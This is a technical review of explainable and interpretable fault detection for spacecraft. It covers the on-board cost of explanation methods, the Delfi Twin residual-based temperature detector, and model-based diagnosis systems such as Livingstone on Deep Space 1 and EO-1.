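Class activation mapping, or CAM, works on convolutional networks, which are common in image analysis. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces a stack of coarse maps, perhaps 7 by 7 cells, that each respond to some pattern in the image. In a suitable network, the final step averages each map and multiplies the average by a learned weight. CAM applies the same weights to the maps before averaging:

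$$L_{\text{CAM}} = \sum_k w_k A^k$$

where $A^k$ is the $k$-th map and $w_k$ its weight for the chosen class. The result is a heatmap of the areas that contributed to the decision. The forward pass has already produced everything in the formula, so CAM adds only a small sum.

Grad-CAM extends this method to networks with other final layers. It replaces $w_k$ with the average gradient of the output with respect to the cells of map $k$, and sets negative values in the weighted sum to zero. It needs a backward pass only through the layers after the chosen maps, so it uses much less memory than a full backward pass.

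Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices*, estimated what would fit on a microcontroller with 512 kB of working memory. The system and an image classifier would leave 184 kB free, and CAM would need about 28 kB. Their catalogue of methods lists Grad-CAM as suitable only for a larger host computer, but they didn't test this or anything else on a physical microcontroller.

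In their tests on an ordinary computer, compressing CAM's 7-by-7 map to a single cell cut the fidelity score from 0.94 to 0.05. The explanation became perfectly stable, but only because it was almost the same for every image. CAM also suits telemetry less well than images. A convolutional network that scans telemetry usually mixes all the sensors in its first layer, so the map can show when something happened but not which sensor recorded it.

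### Delay and energy on a PolarFire chip

Capuano ran a ship detector on a PolarFire development board on the ground, where each image took 55 ms, or about 18 images a second. The thesis's detailed results list an average power of 2.46 watts, or 0.135 joules an image, although its abstract lists under 2 watts. The estimates in the table are these measurements multiplied by the number of passes, and they leave out the time for preparing the altered images.

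| Explanation of one image | Forward passes | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, 196 patches | 196 | 10.8 s | 26.5 J |
| LIME, 1,000 altered copies | 1,000 | 55 s | 135 J |
| Sampled Shapley values, 50 orders of 196 patches | about 9,750 | about 9 min | about 1,320 J |
| Exact Shapley values, 196 patches | about $10^{59}$ | impossible | impossible |

One LIME explanation uses 0.04 watt-hours, which is small compared with the 10–100 watt-hours of battery capacity a small satellite typically has for AI work. That figure includes the power the chip draws whether or not it is running the network, an estimated 1.3 watts. If the chip would have been on anyway, the explanation adds only about 64 joules (0.018 watt-hours).

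The delay is harder to accept. In 55 seconds, the accelerator could check 1,000 more images, and a satellite in low orbit travels nearly 400 kilometres over the ground. The wait doesn't matter to an operator who won't be in contact for three hours, but a drone with one second to respond to a failing motor has time for only about 18 passes.

The same explanation is impractical on older processors. Capuano estimates that ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, would take roughly 20 seconds per pass on a RAD750. A thousand passes would take more than five hours and, at 10 watts, use about 56 watt-hours.

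Telemetry models are usually much smaller than image models, but their energy use also depends on the board. In *Satellite telemetry anomaly detection*, Orava measured an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal data so that poor reproduction signals an anomaly. One pass took 0.011, 0.026 and 0.126 joules on three different boards, so a thousand passes would take between 11 and 126 joules.

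### Explaining only the alarms

Most telemetry is normal, and nobody needs an explanation of it. If a fraction $p$ of samples raises an alarm and each explanation costs $E$ forward passes, the average cost per sample is

$$\bar{C} = 1 + pE$$

passes. With $E = 1{,}000$ and one alarm in 1,000 samples, the average is 2. Explaining every sample would have made it 1,001.

The peak load is unchanged, because the computer still has to run 1,000 passes for each alarm. It must either stop checking new data or share its time and finish the explanation later. Alarms also tend to come in groups. For example, a failing wheel can disturb the pointing, upset other instruments and set off their detectors. Ten alarms at once would keep the PolarFire chip busy with LIME for about nine minutes, so the software needs a rule for which alarm to explain first.

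If only alarms are explained, missed faults get no explanation. Tolay found that explaining only the alarms saved about 51 per cent of the work on the test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless samples. Also explaining the cases where the detector was close to undecided covered only a small fraction of the missed attacks, because the detector had labelled most of them as harmless with high confidence.

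A much lower threshold for explanations covered more of the missed attacks. With XGBoost, explaining every sample whose attack probability was above about 0.7 per cent covered 95 per cent of them, but the saving fell to 23 per cent. Those figures imply that about half of the harmless samples also crossed the threshold. Nearly every sample on a satellite is harmless, so a similar rule could mean explaining about half of all the telemetry. At 1,000 passes per explanation, that would multiply the average load by about 500. A rule this broad is realistic only if each explanation takes a few passes.

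### Making explanations cheaper

The easiest way to reduce computation is to score groups of inputs. One of Koch and colleagues' detectors looks for solar array damage in windows of 72 readings from each of six sensors, or 432 numbers. Occlusion would take 432 passes to score each number separately, but only six to score each sensor's whole series. Computing exact Shapley values for the six sensors would take 64 passes.

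Koch and colleagues measured this detector's speed and energy use on a ground board. At those rates, and assuming four bytes per number, the 64 passes would take about 16 ms and 0.08 joules. Their detector for a pointing sensor takes 13 series and runs more slowly, so exact Shapley values would need 8,192 passes, about 18 seconds and 88 joules. Engineers could reduce this to 64 passes by combining related sensors into six groups, but the operator would then learn only which group mattered, not which sensor in it or at what moment.

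Another approach moves computation to the ground, before launch. FastSHAP trains a second network, the explainer, to produce approximate Shapley values directly from the input. During training, a program picks random subsets of the inputs and adjusts the explainer until its scores for each subset add up to the change in the detector's output. This training doesn't require the exact values. In flight, each explanation takes one pass through the explainer.

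That network needs its own memory. The temperature-monitoring network in the previous section takes 29.5 kB of a 64 kB microcontroller, and an explainer of the same size would leave 5 kB for everything else. The team would also have to retrain and re-upload the explainer whenever the detector changed. Unfamiliar faults are a particular risk because the explainer learned from past data and may give them confident but wrong scores. LIME at least reruns the detector on the input it is explaining.

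Engineers have also built hardware for explanations, although *Non-Uniform Interpolation in Integrated Gradients for Low-Latency Explainable-AI* (2023) describes such work as scarce. It cites Pan and colleagues, who used a Google TPU to speed up a method that trains a small imitation of the model for each input, but calls this approach too slow for quick explanations. It also cites Bhat and colleagues, who computed gradient heatmaps on an FPGA. This shows that a backward pass can run on such a chip, though plain gradients still fail where the output has levelled off. The 2023 paper instead proposes a software method that spaces the points of integrated gradients unevenly to get an answer sooner.

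An FPGA in orbit could receive such a circuit by radio. Capuano describes a navigation unit, tested on the ground, in which a new version of the accelerator circuit made satellite detection 3.3 times as fast and halved the energy per image, with no change to the board. However, the ship detector's design already fills about 72 per cent of its chip's logic, so a circuit for explanations would have to fit in the remainder or temporarily replace the detector. The radiation-tolerant PolarFire can be reprogrammed up to 500 times in orbit. With one alarm a day, loading the explainer and then restoring the detector each time would reach that limit after 250 days.

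## Can a fault detector be simple enough to explain itself?

An interpretable detector needs none of the extra computation described in the previous section, because the satellite can send the numbers the detector used to make its decision. But a detector this simple may miss faults or raise too many false alarms.

In *Embedded Spacecraft Fault Detection*, Phillips (2026) designed and tested a detector of this kind for Delft University of Technology's Delfi Twin satellite. It monitors the temperatures of the battery, a microcontroller and four outer panels, each sampled every 15 seconds. The detector has not flown, and the tests used simulated telemetry, a development board and old recordings from another satellite.

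### From a temperature reading to an alarm

A satellite in low orbit warms up in sunlight and cools in the Earth's shadow about 15 times a day. A fixed limit has to allow for the hottest and coldest points of that cycle, so a battery that is 1.5 °C too warm while in shadow will usually stay within it. The Delfi Twin detector instead compares each reading with the temperature expected at that point in the orbit:

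$$T_{\text{base},j}(t) = f_{\text{stretch},j}(\theta_T, \theta_E) + f_{\text{annual},j}(t)$$

Here $j$ is the sensor, and the two angles place the satellite in its cycle of heating and cooling. The first term is a template of one orbit, with a heating curve and a cooling curve both based on the stretched exponential, $e^{-(t/\tau)^\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, this is the ordinary curve of an object settling to a new temperature, and other values of $\beta$ change its shape to fit each sensor. The second term follows the slow change in sunlight over the year.

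A more accurate predictor does not necessarily make a better detector. A model that keeps learning from the latest readings can soon learn to predict the fault too, which makes the residual disappear. Phillips therefore kept the template's numbers constant after training and left out small effects such as the ripple from the satellite's spin.

The detector then calculates the residual and scales it by its normal spread:

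$$r_{j,t} = T^{\text{obs}}_{j,t} - T_{\text{base},j}(t), \qquad z_{j,t} = \frac{r_{j,t} - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

The mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ come from fault-free data, so the same alarm limits can work for both a steady battery and a panel whose temperature varies more. $z$ is positive when the temperature is higher than expected and negative when it is lower.

A single reading meets the alarm condition if $z$ is above 3 or below −3. Smaller deviations count only if they last. For these, the detector keeps two running totals for each sensor, one for heat and one for cold:

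$$C^+_t = \max(0,\; C^+_{t-1} + z_t - 0.25), \qquad C^-_t = \max(0,\; C^-_{t-1} - z_t - 0.25)$$

Subtracting 0.25 each time stops ordinary fluctuations from building up. The alarm condition is also met when either total passes 4.

Suppose the template gives 14.00 °C for the battery, and the sensor reads 14.39 °C. One of the thesis's examples implies a normal spread of 0.26 °C for the battery, so $z$ is 1.5. That is half the limit for a single reading, but if the battery stays 0.39 °C too warm, the heat total grows as follows.

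| Reading | Time | $z$ | $C^+$ | Alarm condition | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | 1.5 | 1.25 | no | none |
| 2 | 15 s | 1.5 | 2.50 | no | none |
| 3 | 30 s | 1.5 | 3.75 | no | none |
| 4 | 45 s | 1.5 | 5.00 | yes | none |
| 5 | 60 s | 1.5 | 6.25 | yes | opens |

An event opens when two of the last three readings meet the alarm condition, and closes when three in a row do not. The detector discards events shorter than five readings.

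The detector also ignores a jump in a single reading if the next three are close to normal. It clears both totals after eight quiet readings in a row. Without that rule, 20 readings at $z = 1.5$ would build the heat total up to 25, and the total would take 21 minutes to fall back to 4 after the battery returned to normal. If a reading is missing, the detector closes the event at once and records that the data stopped, not that the temperature recovered.

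### What the satellite sends

The detector sends an evidence packet when an event opens and another when it ends. The main fields are these:

| Question | Fields in the packet |
|---|---|
| Where and when? | sensor, event number, first reading, length, whether the event is opening or ending |
| How abnormal? | largest and final residual, in degrees and in normal spreads; direction over the whole event and at its peak |
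| Why did it raise an alarm? | number of readings that met the alarm condition, highest value of each running total, the tests that had triggered at the start, the tests that triggered at any time |
| How did it end? | return to normal, or loss of data |

The packets averaged 114 bytes, with a maximum of 132. Two average packets take about 230 bytes, while sending every four-byte reading from all six sensors during a 23-minute event would take about 2,250 bytes.

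Phillips decodes one packet from the simulation. The battery was hotter than expected for 23.2 minutes, by up to 1.47 °C, or 5.6 times its normal spread. Both the single-reading limit and the heat total had triggered. The packet gives loss of data as the reason the event ended, so the operator shouldn't assume that the battery recovered. (The thesis's text describes the same event as ending normally, a discrepancy that would matter to an operator.)

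Such a packet is perfectly faithful to the detector, because its fields come directly from the calculation that raised the alarm. But it doesn't identify the cause of the fault. A warm battery could be the result of a stuck heater, a failing cell, a badly calibrated sensor or a change in the satellite's surroundings, and one temperature reading isn't enough to tell which.

The decoded event shows why this restraint is sensible. It was a self-heating fault, which the simulation starts in the microcontroller and applies to the battery at about a third of the strength. If the packet had reported a battery fault, the operator would have looked at the wrong part. Identifying the right part requires knowing how the parts affect each other, which some diagnostic systems get from a model of the spacecraft.

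### Tests on simulated faults

Phillips simulated five years of telemetry, using one to train the predictor, two to tune the alarm rules and two for the final test. The final test included 36 events that should have triggered an alarm, and the detector caught all of them. The test also included 207 harmless disturbances, such as brief spikes and extra noise. These caused 13 false alarms in 730 days, or about one every eight weeks.

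Only six of the 36 events were thermal faults. The other 30 were sensor or data problems: frozen values and sudden calibration steps. The six may be just three separate incidents, because the simulation labels each affected sensor separately and each of its thermal faults affects two. With just three independent faults, a detector that misses 30% of such faults on average would still find all three about a third of the time.

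The simulated data also follow the same kind of orbit template as the predictor, so normal readings fit it unusually well. Phillips acknowledges that this may make the results optimistic.

The detector caught most events quickly. The median delay was 32 seconds for a battery in thermal runaway (rapid, self-sustaining overheating) and 79 seconds for self-heating. Heater failures took about 13 minutes to detect, partly because they develop gradually and partly because of gaps in the data. The simulation removes about 21 minutes of data from every orbit to represent lost radio contact. A detector on board reads the sensors directly, so it should have fewer gaps.

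The thesis also compares the full detector with simpler versions and with adaptive limits. Adaptive limits, which use no orbit template, raise an alarm when a temperature is too far from the average of the last few readings, measured in standard deviations of those readings. The table gives the 95th-percentile delay for detected events.

| Detector | Events found | All alarms in two years | False alarms per day | Delay |
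|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full detector | 100% | 51 | 0.018 | 282 s |
| Single-reading limit on residuals | 86.1% | 233 | 0.163 | 548 s |
| Full detector without running totals | 80.6% | 35 | 0 | 601 s |
| Full detector without the rules for harmless disturbances | 100% | 94 | 0.077 | 282 s |
| Adaptive limits, strict setting | 41.7% | 18 | 0.004 | 1,376 s |
| Adaptive limits, sensitive setting | 91.7% | 34,516 | 47.2 | 1,861 s |

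Adaptive limits fail on slow faults because the average drifts along with the temperature. The sensitive setting compensates by raising 34,516 brief alarms. Adding the five-reading minimum would not help, because only two of those alarms lasted longer than two readings.

The running totals clearly help with weak, lasting faults, but the rules for opening and closing events made little difference. Without them, the detector still found everything and raised slightly fewer false alarms, though Phillips kept them as a precaution. Engineers can test an interpretable detector this way, removing one rule at a time to see what it contributes.

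### Tests on a microcontroller

For the hardware test, a computer sent simulated readings over a cable to an STM32L4, a low-power microcontroller. The board took an average of 0.59 ms per reading, or 0.60 ms with a correction for predictor errors. The slowest reading took 12.8 ms because the board was also sending a packet. Processing readings from six sensors would take about 3.6 ms every 15 seconds. The program occupied 56–57 kB of permanent memory and about 3.4 kB of working memory. The thesis doesn't include a direct power measurement.

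The board's results mostly matched those of the desktop version. With the correction on, the two produced the same sequence of events in 35 of the 36 test windows that contained a real event, and the board missed no real events. But in the windows with harmless disturbances, the board produced 22 completed events that the desktop version did not. The figure of 13 false events in two years comes from the desktop version, so the board would probably raise more.

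The temperature-monitoring network described earlier needs far more working memory than the Delfi Twin detector and takes about 0.12 seconds per pass on a slower microcontroller. It outputs a probability that something is wrong. Explaining one output with LIME, at a thousand passes, would take about two minutes, whereas the Delfi Twin detector's explanation is ready when the event opens. The chips and tasks differ too much for this comparison to show which detects faults better.

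### When the expected temperature is wrong

The detector's main weakness is its reliance on the template. If the template stays slightly wrong, the error accumulates in the running totals as a lasting fault would. An error of 0.5 °C in the battery's expected temperature gives a $z$ of about 1.9. That adds about 1.7 to the total at every reading, so an event opens within a minute.

Such errors are likely in a real mission. A sensor's calibration can drift, the outer surfaces can absorb more sunlight as they age, and switching on an instrument can change how heat moves through the satellite. Phillips simulated the effect by shifting the temperatures without changing the template. A shift of 0.5 °C on all six sensors caused about 93 false events a day, or roughly one per sensor per orbit, presumably because each data gap closed the event and the error then opened a new one.

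The proposed remedy is to let the expected temperature move slowly:

$$T_{\text{corr},j}(t) = T_{\text{base},j}(t) + b_{\text{common}}(t) + b_{\text{local},j}(t)$$

Each sensor gets the same common correction and its own local correction. The table shows the percentage of monitoring time, across all six sensors, that the detector spent in false alarm.

| Simulated error | No correction | Common only | Local only | Both |
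|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| All sensors 0.5 °C too warm | 76.48 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Slow ageing, up to 2 °C | 70.52 | 47.95 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Battery 0.5 °C too warm | 12.85 | 30.53 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

When only the battery had an error, the common correction more than doubled the time in false alarm because it shifted the expected temperatures of five healthy sensors to suit the battery. The local correction solved that problem, and the detector still found every fault in these tests. But the local correction creates a more serious risk. If a real fault warms the battery slowly, the correction can treat the extra heat as normal and hide the fault.

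Phillips placed several limits on the correction to reduce this risk. It moves at a rate of 0.007 per reading, so it would take about 25 minutes to absorb half of a steady error. It stops updating when $z$ is above 6 or below −6, when data are missing, and around the times the satellite enters or leaves shadow. The common part changes only if the sensors roughly agree, and the local part cannot exceed 0.5 °C. The correction can only raise or lower the whole temperature curve, because changing the curve's shape or timing could hide faults more easily.

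Faults can still go undetected under these limits. The self-heating event in the decoded packet peaked at a $z$ of 5.6, so the limit of 6 would not have stopped the correction from learning during it. A battery fault that added 0.4 °C over several days would stay within every limit and might never raise an alarm.

In the test on the board, the battery's temperature rose by 1.3 °C over 83 hours to represent ageing. The detector raised 56 events without the correction and none with it. A failing battery that warmed along the same curve would have given the same readings, so the detector with the correction would have raised no events for it either. The correction reached 1.28 °C, so the limit of 0.5 °C cannot have applied in that test.

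Phillips recommends freezing the correction during suspected faults and showing its value to operators. The value currently appears in the debugging output but not in the evidence packet. Adding it would take only a few bytes, and an operator who learned that the battery's expected temperature had moved by 1.28 °C in three and a half days would have good reason to investigate. Without the value, the packet describes the calculation correctly, but the operator can't tell that the definition of "normal" has changed.

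### Recordings from a satellite in orbit

FUNcube-1 is a small satellite whose temperature records run from 2013 to 2023. Phillips chose six periods with features such as a frozen or spiking sensor, unusually warm orbits and a gap in the data, then ran the method on the ground using data from those periods. The method flagged 25 events in total.

Nobody knows which of these were real faults, so the recordings can't be used to calculate a detection or false-alarm rate. They also cover only the outer panels, whereas the simulated faults were in the battery, heater and microcontroller. Phillips fitted the predictor using data from before and after each period, which was easier than fitting it in flight, where a satellite has no access to later readings.

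The recordings show that the residuals remain readable on messy data, and they contain a likely example of the template problem. One panel had no events during a period in early August 2014, but seven during a period two weeks later and six during another in early September. The ripple in its temperature had changed, which suggests the satellite was spinning differently. The alarms correctly indicated that the panel no longer matched its expected temperature, but the equipment had probably not failed.

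### Interpretable models or explained networks?

The Delfi Twin detector follows an approach that Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, defended in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. If a post hoc explanation matched an opaque model in every case, it could replace that model. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong some of the time, and its user can't easily tell when.

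Rudin also disputes that interpretable models are usually less accurate. She argues that when the inputs are meaningful measurements rather than raw pixels, careful work often produces a simple model that performs about as well as a complex one. In one of her examples, a few short rules about age, sex and criminal record predicted re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system used in American courts. Her argument seems to apply well to telemetry, because every input has a name, a unit and a physical meaning.

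The usual objection to a simple detector is that some faults are visible only across many measurements at once. The Delfi Twin detector examines each sensor separately, which Phillips lists as a disadvantage of its predictor, accepted for simplicity. Suppose all six temperatures are too high by 0.2 of their normal spread. Each sensor's total gains 0.2 per reading but loses 0.25, so none builds up.

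That example shows a problem with checking sensors separately, not with interpretable models in general. If the six sensors' fluctuations are independent, their average has a spread $\sqrt{6}$ times smaller, so the same warming is 0.49 spreads. A running total on the average would pass 4 after 17 readings, or about four minutes. The benefit is smaller if the fluctuations are shared, as they often are for temperatures. An operator can understand an average of six temperatures as easily as one temperature, but nobody could follow a formula with 200 currents, speeds and temperatures during a ten-minute contact, even if every number in it were visible.

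The published comparisons on spacecraft telemetry don't settle the dispute. The Delfi Twin simulation can't test the reply, because its thermal faults shift one main sensor by at least 5 °C, about 20 times the battery's normal spread. The comparison with adaptive limits supports part of Rudin's case, because the better detector gained its accuracy from knowledge of the orbit and remained readable.

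A well-known opaque detector also gives the reply less support than its reputation suggests. In *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding*, Hundman and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on telemetry from NASA's SMAP satellite and Curiosity rover, with information about commands as extra input, and raised alarms from the residuals. They used a separate network for each measurement, partly so that engineers could trace an alarm to a particular measurement. The network replaces the orbit template, but much of the explanation is still a residual that people can read.

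Wu and Keogh (2021) later criticised the same NASA data in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed and are Creating the Illusion of Progress*. Many of the faults are so obvious that a single line of code can find them, so a high score on this data doesn't show that a neural network was necessary. Kotowski and colleagues published ESA's own benchmark in 2024, which uses labelled telemetry from real missions and covers both simple statistical methods and neural networks. They concluded that new approaches are needed to meet operators' needs, a finding that favours neither type of method.

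Current practice on the ground is also fairly simple. Operators commonly supplement threshold alarms with statistical pattern matching to find recurring anomalies, and the work remains slow and expensive (Dijkstra, 2025). A residual-based detector would therefore be an improvement that many operators could understand without learning a new kind of explanation.

For a satellite with six temperatures to monitor, the interpretable detector is the better first choice, as long as someone keeps checking the template. A larger spacecraft could add a network to look for faults spread across many measurements. Even on small hardware, the detector and the temperature-monitoring network could run side by side, since together they would need about 33 kB of working memory. The satellite would then need a post hoc explanation only when the network raised an alarm and the interpretable detector did not.

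## Can a spacecraft diagnose a fault by reasoning from a model of itself?

The Delfi Twin detector could report a hot battery but could not trace the heat to the microcontroller, because it had no model of how the parts affect each other. In model-based diagnosis, engineers build such a model of the spacecraft, and a general-purpose program uses it to search for the failures that best explain the readings, without needing examples of past faults.

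The model lists the components, the modes each one can be in, and the connections between them. A switch, for instance, can be on, off, stuck on or stuck off. Sensors are components too, so the program can conclude that a thermometer has failed and that the equipment it measures is fine.

### A battery, a switch and a heater

Suppose a battery powers a heater through a switch, and a thermometer sits on the heater. In the model, a charged battery supplies 28 volts, a closed switch passes the voltage on, a working heater draws current and warms up, and a working thermometer shows the true temperature. The flight software commands the switch to close, but the thermometer still reads cold. If all four parts worked, it would show the heater warming up, so at least one part must have failed. A set of assumptions that cannot all be true, like the assumptions here that each part works, is called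 a conflict.

Each further reading shortens the list of suspects:

| Reading | Single failures that still fit |
|---|---|
| Heater stays cold | battery flat, switch stuck off, heater broken, thermometer failed |
| Battery voltage is normal | switch stuck off, heater broken, thermometer failed |
| Voltage after the switch is normal | heater broken, thermometer failed |
| No current flows | heater broken |

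This list serves as the explanation because, unlike attribution scores, it gives physical causes, and an operator can check which reading ruled out each candidate. Other combinations of faults remain possible. For example, the thermometer and the current sensor could both have failed, but two failures at once are less likely than one, so that combination ranks lower.

The program can't check every combination of modes in a larger model, since even twelve switches with seven modes each have nearly 14 billion. It therefore starts with the most likely combination and uses each conflict to skip others. After the first reading above, for example, it considers only combinations in which at least one of the four parts has failed. Engineers call this method conflict-directed best-first search.

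The accuracy of the diagnosis depends on the accuracy of the model. If the engineers left out a fuse between the switch and the heater, a blown fuse would produce the same four readings. The program would then wrongly diagnose a heater fault, even though its explanation accurately reflected the model.

### Deep Space 1

Livingstone, a diagnosis program developed by engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center, first flew in May 1999 on Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology. It was part of Remote Agent, software that planned the probe's activities, carried them out and responded to faults. The probe had a 20 MHz RAD6000, a radiation-hardened processor, and 128 MB of memory (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999, *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*). Remote Agent could use 32 MB of that memory and up to 45 per cent of the processor's time. When the planner was idle, Livingstone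 and the program that carried out the plans together used about 20 per cent of the processor's time (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000, *Remote Agent Experiment*).

Livingstone worked with categories, so other programs first sorted each measurement into ranges such as high, normal or low. In one example from Bernard and colleagues, the software commands a switch to turn off, but the sensor still shows a current of 0.3 amperes. Livingstone infers that the switch is still on and recommends repeating the command.

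The team couldn't count on a real fault during the experiment, so it fed false readings to the software in flight. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* reports that Livingstone diagnosed a failed electronics unit, which Remote Agent fixed by reactivating it, and then recognized that a sensor had failed rather than the device it measured. The last simulated fault was a thruster that would not fire. Livingstone's model could narrow the cause only to a pair of thruster valves, but that was precise enough because the same change of control mode would deal with a failure in either.

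The first run ended early because two processes in the plan-execution software were each waiting for the other. This had never happened on the ground, despite thousands of opportunities, and Livingstone had not caused it. A six-hour run later that week completed the objectives. During that run, supporting software outside the model failed to confirm a change in the ion engine's state, so Remote Agent's estimate of the spacecraft's state no longer matched the actual state. Nayak and colleagues describe the mismatch as benign.

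### Earth Observing-1

Livingstone 2 could track several explanations over time and revise them. In September 2004, engineers uploaded it to Earth Observing-1 (EO-1), an Earth-imaging satellite. The software ran on a Mongoose-5, a radiation-hardened processor that executed about 8 million instructions per second and also operated the satellite's data recorder. Livingstone 2's model covered the recorder and two imaging instruments, as Hayden, Sweet and colleagues describe in *Advanced Diagnostic System on Earth Observing One*.

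Hayden, Sweet and Shulman report in *Lessons Learned in the Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One Flight Experiment* that 16 of the team's 17 test scenarios succeeded in orbit. Fifteen of the 17 included a simulated fault. In one scenario, the power supply for an instrument's cover failed, so the cover did not move. Livingstone 2 identified the power supply as the fault, because a working cover also stays still without power. A power failure could set off many of the satellite's ordinary threshold alarms at once, but those alarms would not identify the common cause.

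In another scenario in orbit, a sensor kept reporting that a cover was not fully open after a command to open it. Livingstone 2 listed two possible causes, a failed sensor or a cover stuck partway. The satellite later commanded the cover to close, and a second sensor reported that it had closed fully. This ruled out a stuck cover, leaving the failed sensor as the only possibility.

That evidence came from a cover closure that was already scheduled. *Applying Active Diagnosis to Space Systems by On-Board Control Procedures* (2019) proposes a framework for choosing commands so that each one narrows the list of possible faults. The method could save hours when no operator is in contact, but a test command can be risky, for example if it opens a valve on a leaking fuel line.

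The slow processor also affected the explanations. In one test, Livingstone 2 reached its computing limit after finding only one of two equally likely double faults, so it returned two candidates instead of the three that a complete search would have found. An operator could easily take such a list as complete, so the message should report whether the search finished.

Livingstone 2 could also produce the reasoning behind a diagnosis, but this function did not fly. It was part of the debugging code, and using it from the ground would have required extra downlink capacity, a new type of telemetry packet and a way for operators to send queries. Operators received the suspects and their ranks but not the steps that eliminated the alternatives. An engineer could probably work out those steps by hand for a model of three devices, but not having them would be a serious loss for a whole spacecraft.

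The software ran for at least 143 days in total. No real fault occurred in the equipment it covered, so the long runs tested its false alarms and not its ability to diagnose. It raised false alarms on two occasions, both because it had not received information about a command in time or at all. On the second, the processor was fully loaded, and the effect of a command reached Livingstone 2 before the notice of the command did. (The paper's conclusion credits that 55-day run with no false alarms, but its detailed results include this one.)

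### Why missions did not adopt it

No spacecraft project went on to use Livingstone in operations, and Kurien and Moreno (2010), in *Intrinsic Hurdles in Applying Automated Diagnosis and Recovery to Spacecraft*, knew of none that had adopted any other model-based diagnosis system. Their involvement in flying both versions of Livingstone makes their assessment more credible. They propose estimating, for a completed mission, the most that a perfect onboard diagnosis and recovery system could have been worth.

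Onboard diagnosis can have little value even if the software works perfectly. Suppose a mission has a 20 per cent chance of a serious fault, the model covers half of such faults, and waiting for ground controllers would do harm in one case out of ten. With these invented numbers, the system would make a difference on one mission in a hundred, but every mission would pay to build and test the model.

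The EO-1 experiment took about a year from project start to flight, even though its model covered only three devices. When the satellite's planner gained seven new activities, the team didn't have the resources to model them fully and made minimal changes instead. Updating the model was still easier than updating the program, because the team could send a new model without repeating the full code upload, which took several days or more.

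Many of the difficulties came from fitting the model to an existing satellite. Livingstone 2 could not observe commands from the ground or internal commands from instruments, so other software had to reconstruct some of them. It also had to start with the satellite in a known idle state, or its predictions would be wrong from the beginning. Waiting for telemetry took 8 to 40 seconds, which is acceptable for a camera cover but far too long for a drone's motor.

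The model also worked only with categories, so the team left out attitude control and power, where gradual changes matter. To diagnose a reaction wheel whose friction grows over several days, the model would first need a residual-based detector to turn the drift into a category such as "current too high". The two methods complement each other because the detector can measure how far a reading has moved and the model can identify possible causes.

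Livingstone could deal with faults that nobody had modelled. Each component could have an "unknown" mode, which fitted any behaviour that its other modes didn't. This let the program locate a fault without a model of it. But the program could also identify a healthy component as faulty when the real mistake was a missing connection in the model.

### Calculating the probabilities in advance

Livingstone's ranks are rough measures of how likely each failure is, whereas a Bayesian network uses probabilities. The network is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, such as from a broken heater to a cold reading, and a table of probabilities for each effect given its causes. ESA's *Fault detection, isolation and recovery* describes a project in which ESA studied this approach for onboard diagnosis more than two decades ago.

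In the heater example, suppose the battery and the switch have already checked out. The heater is broken with a probability of 0.001, the thermometer has failed with a probability of 0.002, and the current sensor has failed with a probability of 0.001. Assume also that a failed thermometer always shows cold and a failed current sensor always shows zero. The probability of any set of readings is then

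$$F = 0.001\,\lambda_{\text{cold}}\lambda_{\text{zero}} + 0.999\,(0.002\,\lambda_{\text{cold}} + 0.998\,\lambda_{\text{warm}})(0.001\,\lambda_{\text{zero}} + 0.999\,\lambda_{\text{flow}})$$

The first term covers a broken heater and the second a working one. Each $\lambda$ is 1 if it agrees with the reading and 0 if it doesn't. If a reading is missing, all of its $\lambda$s are 1.

With a cold reading from the thermometer and no reading yet from the current sensor, the first term is 0.001 and the second is about 0.002. The probability that the heater is broken is therefore about 33 per cent, and the thermometer is more likely to be at fault. When the current sensor then shows zero, the second term falls to about 0.000002, and the probability of a broken heater rises to 99.8 per cent. An operator gets the same list as before, with a measure of how strongly the readings support each possible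 fault.

The formula takes eight multiplications and three additions, whatever the readings are. Compiling a network means deriving such a formula for the whole system on the ground, in a compact form that reuses intermediate results. The flight computer then runs a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications. Livingstone's search, by contrast, can take much longer for one fault than for another, which makes it hard to guarantee an answer by a deadline. The compiled formula, however, can become too large for the computer's memory if many components affect each other.

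Researchers at NASA Ames tested the method on ADAPT, a laboratory power system with batteries, relays and electrical loads like those of a spacecraft. They can create faults in it on purpose, so they know the true causes. *Probabilistic Model-Based Diagnosis* (Mengshoel, Chavira and colleagues, 2010) describes a 503-node network compiled for ADAPT. Finding the most probable explanation took an average of 0.26 ms on a ground computer. The time varied, with a standard deviation of 0.20 ms, even though the number of operations was predictable. A processor 100 times slower would need only about 26 ms on average.

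Ricks and Mengshoel report that their diagnosis program, based on the same method, also did best among the entries tested on ADAPT in a 2009 competition. These results are better evidence of diagnostic accuracy than the EO-1 tests because the faults occurred in a physical power system. But the laboratory system wasn't subject to the radiation, ageing or patchy telemetry that affect a spacecraft, and its engineers could inspect it whenever the model seemed wrong.

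### Newer systems

JPL has continued to work on model-based diagnosis with software called MONSID. In one result JPL presents, MONSID traced a fault to a reaction wheel's speed sensor. An operator could otherwise mistake such a fault for one in the wheel itself. The suggested next steps were to use MONSID to analyse mission data on the ground and possibly to run it on board without control of the spacecraft.

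NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center has taken a broader approach with OnAIR, an open-source platform for running AI programs on spacecraft and drones. *OnAIR* (Gizzi, Chase and colleagues, 2025) describes four kinds of plugin, for representing knowledge, learning, planning and combining the results into decisions. Each plugin must include a function called "render reasoning", but the paper doesn't describe a built-in method for explaining decisions, so the quality of any explanation depends on the plugin. A plugin with a model-based diagnosis program could return a list of suspect components, while one with a neural network might return only a score.

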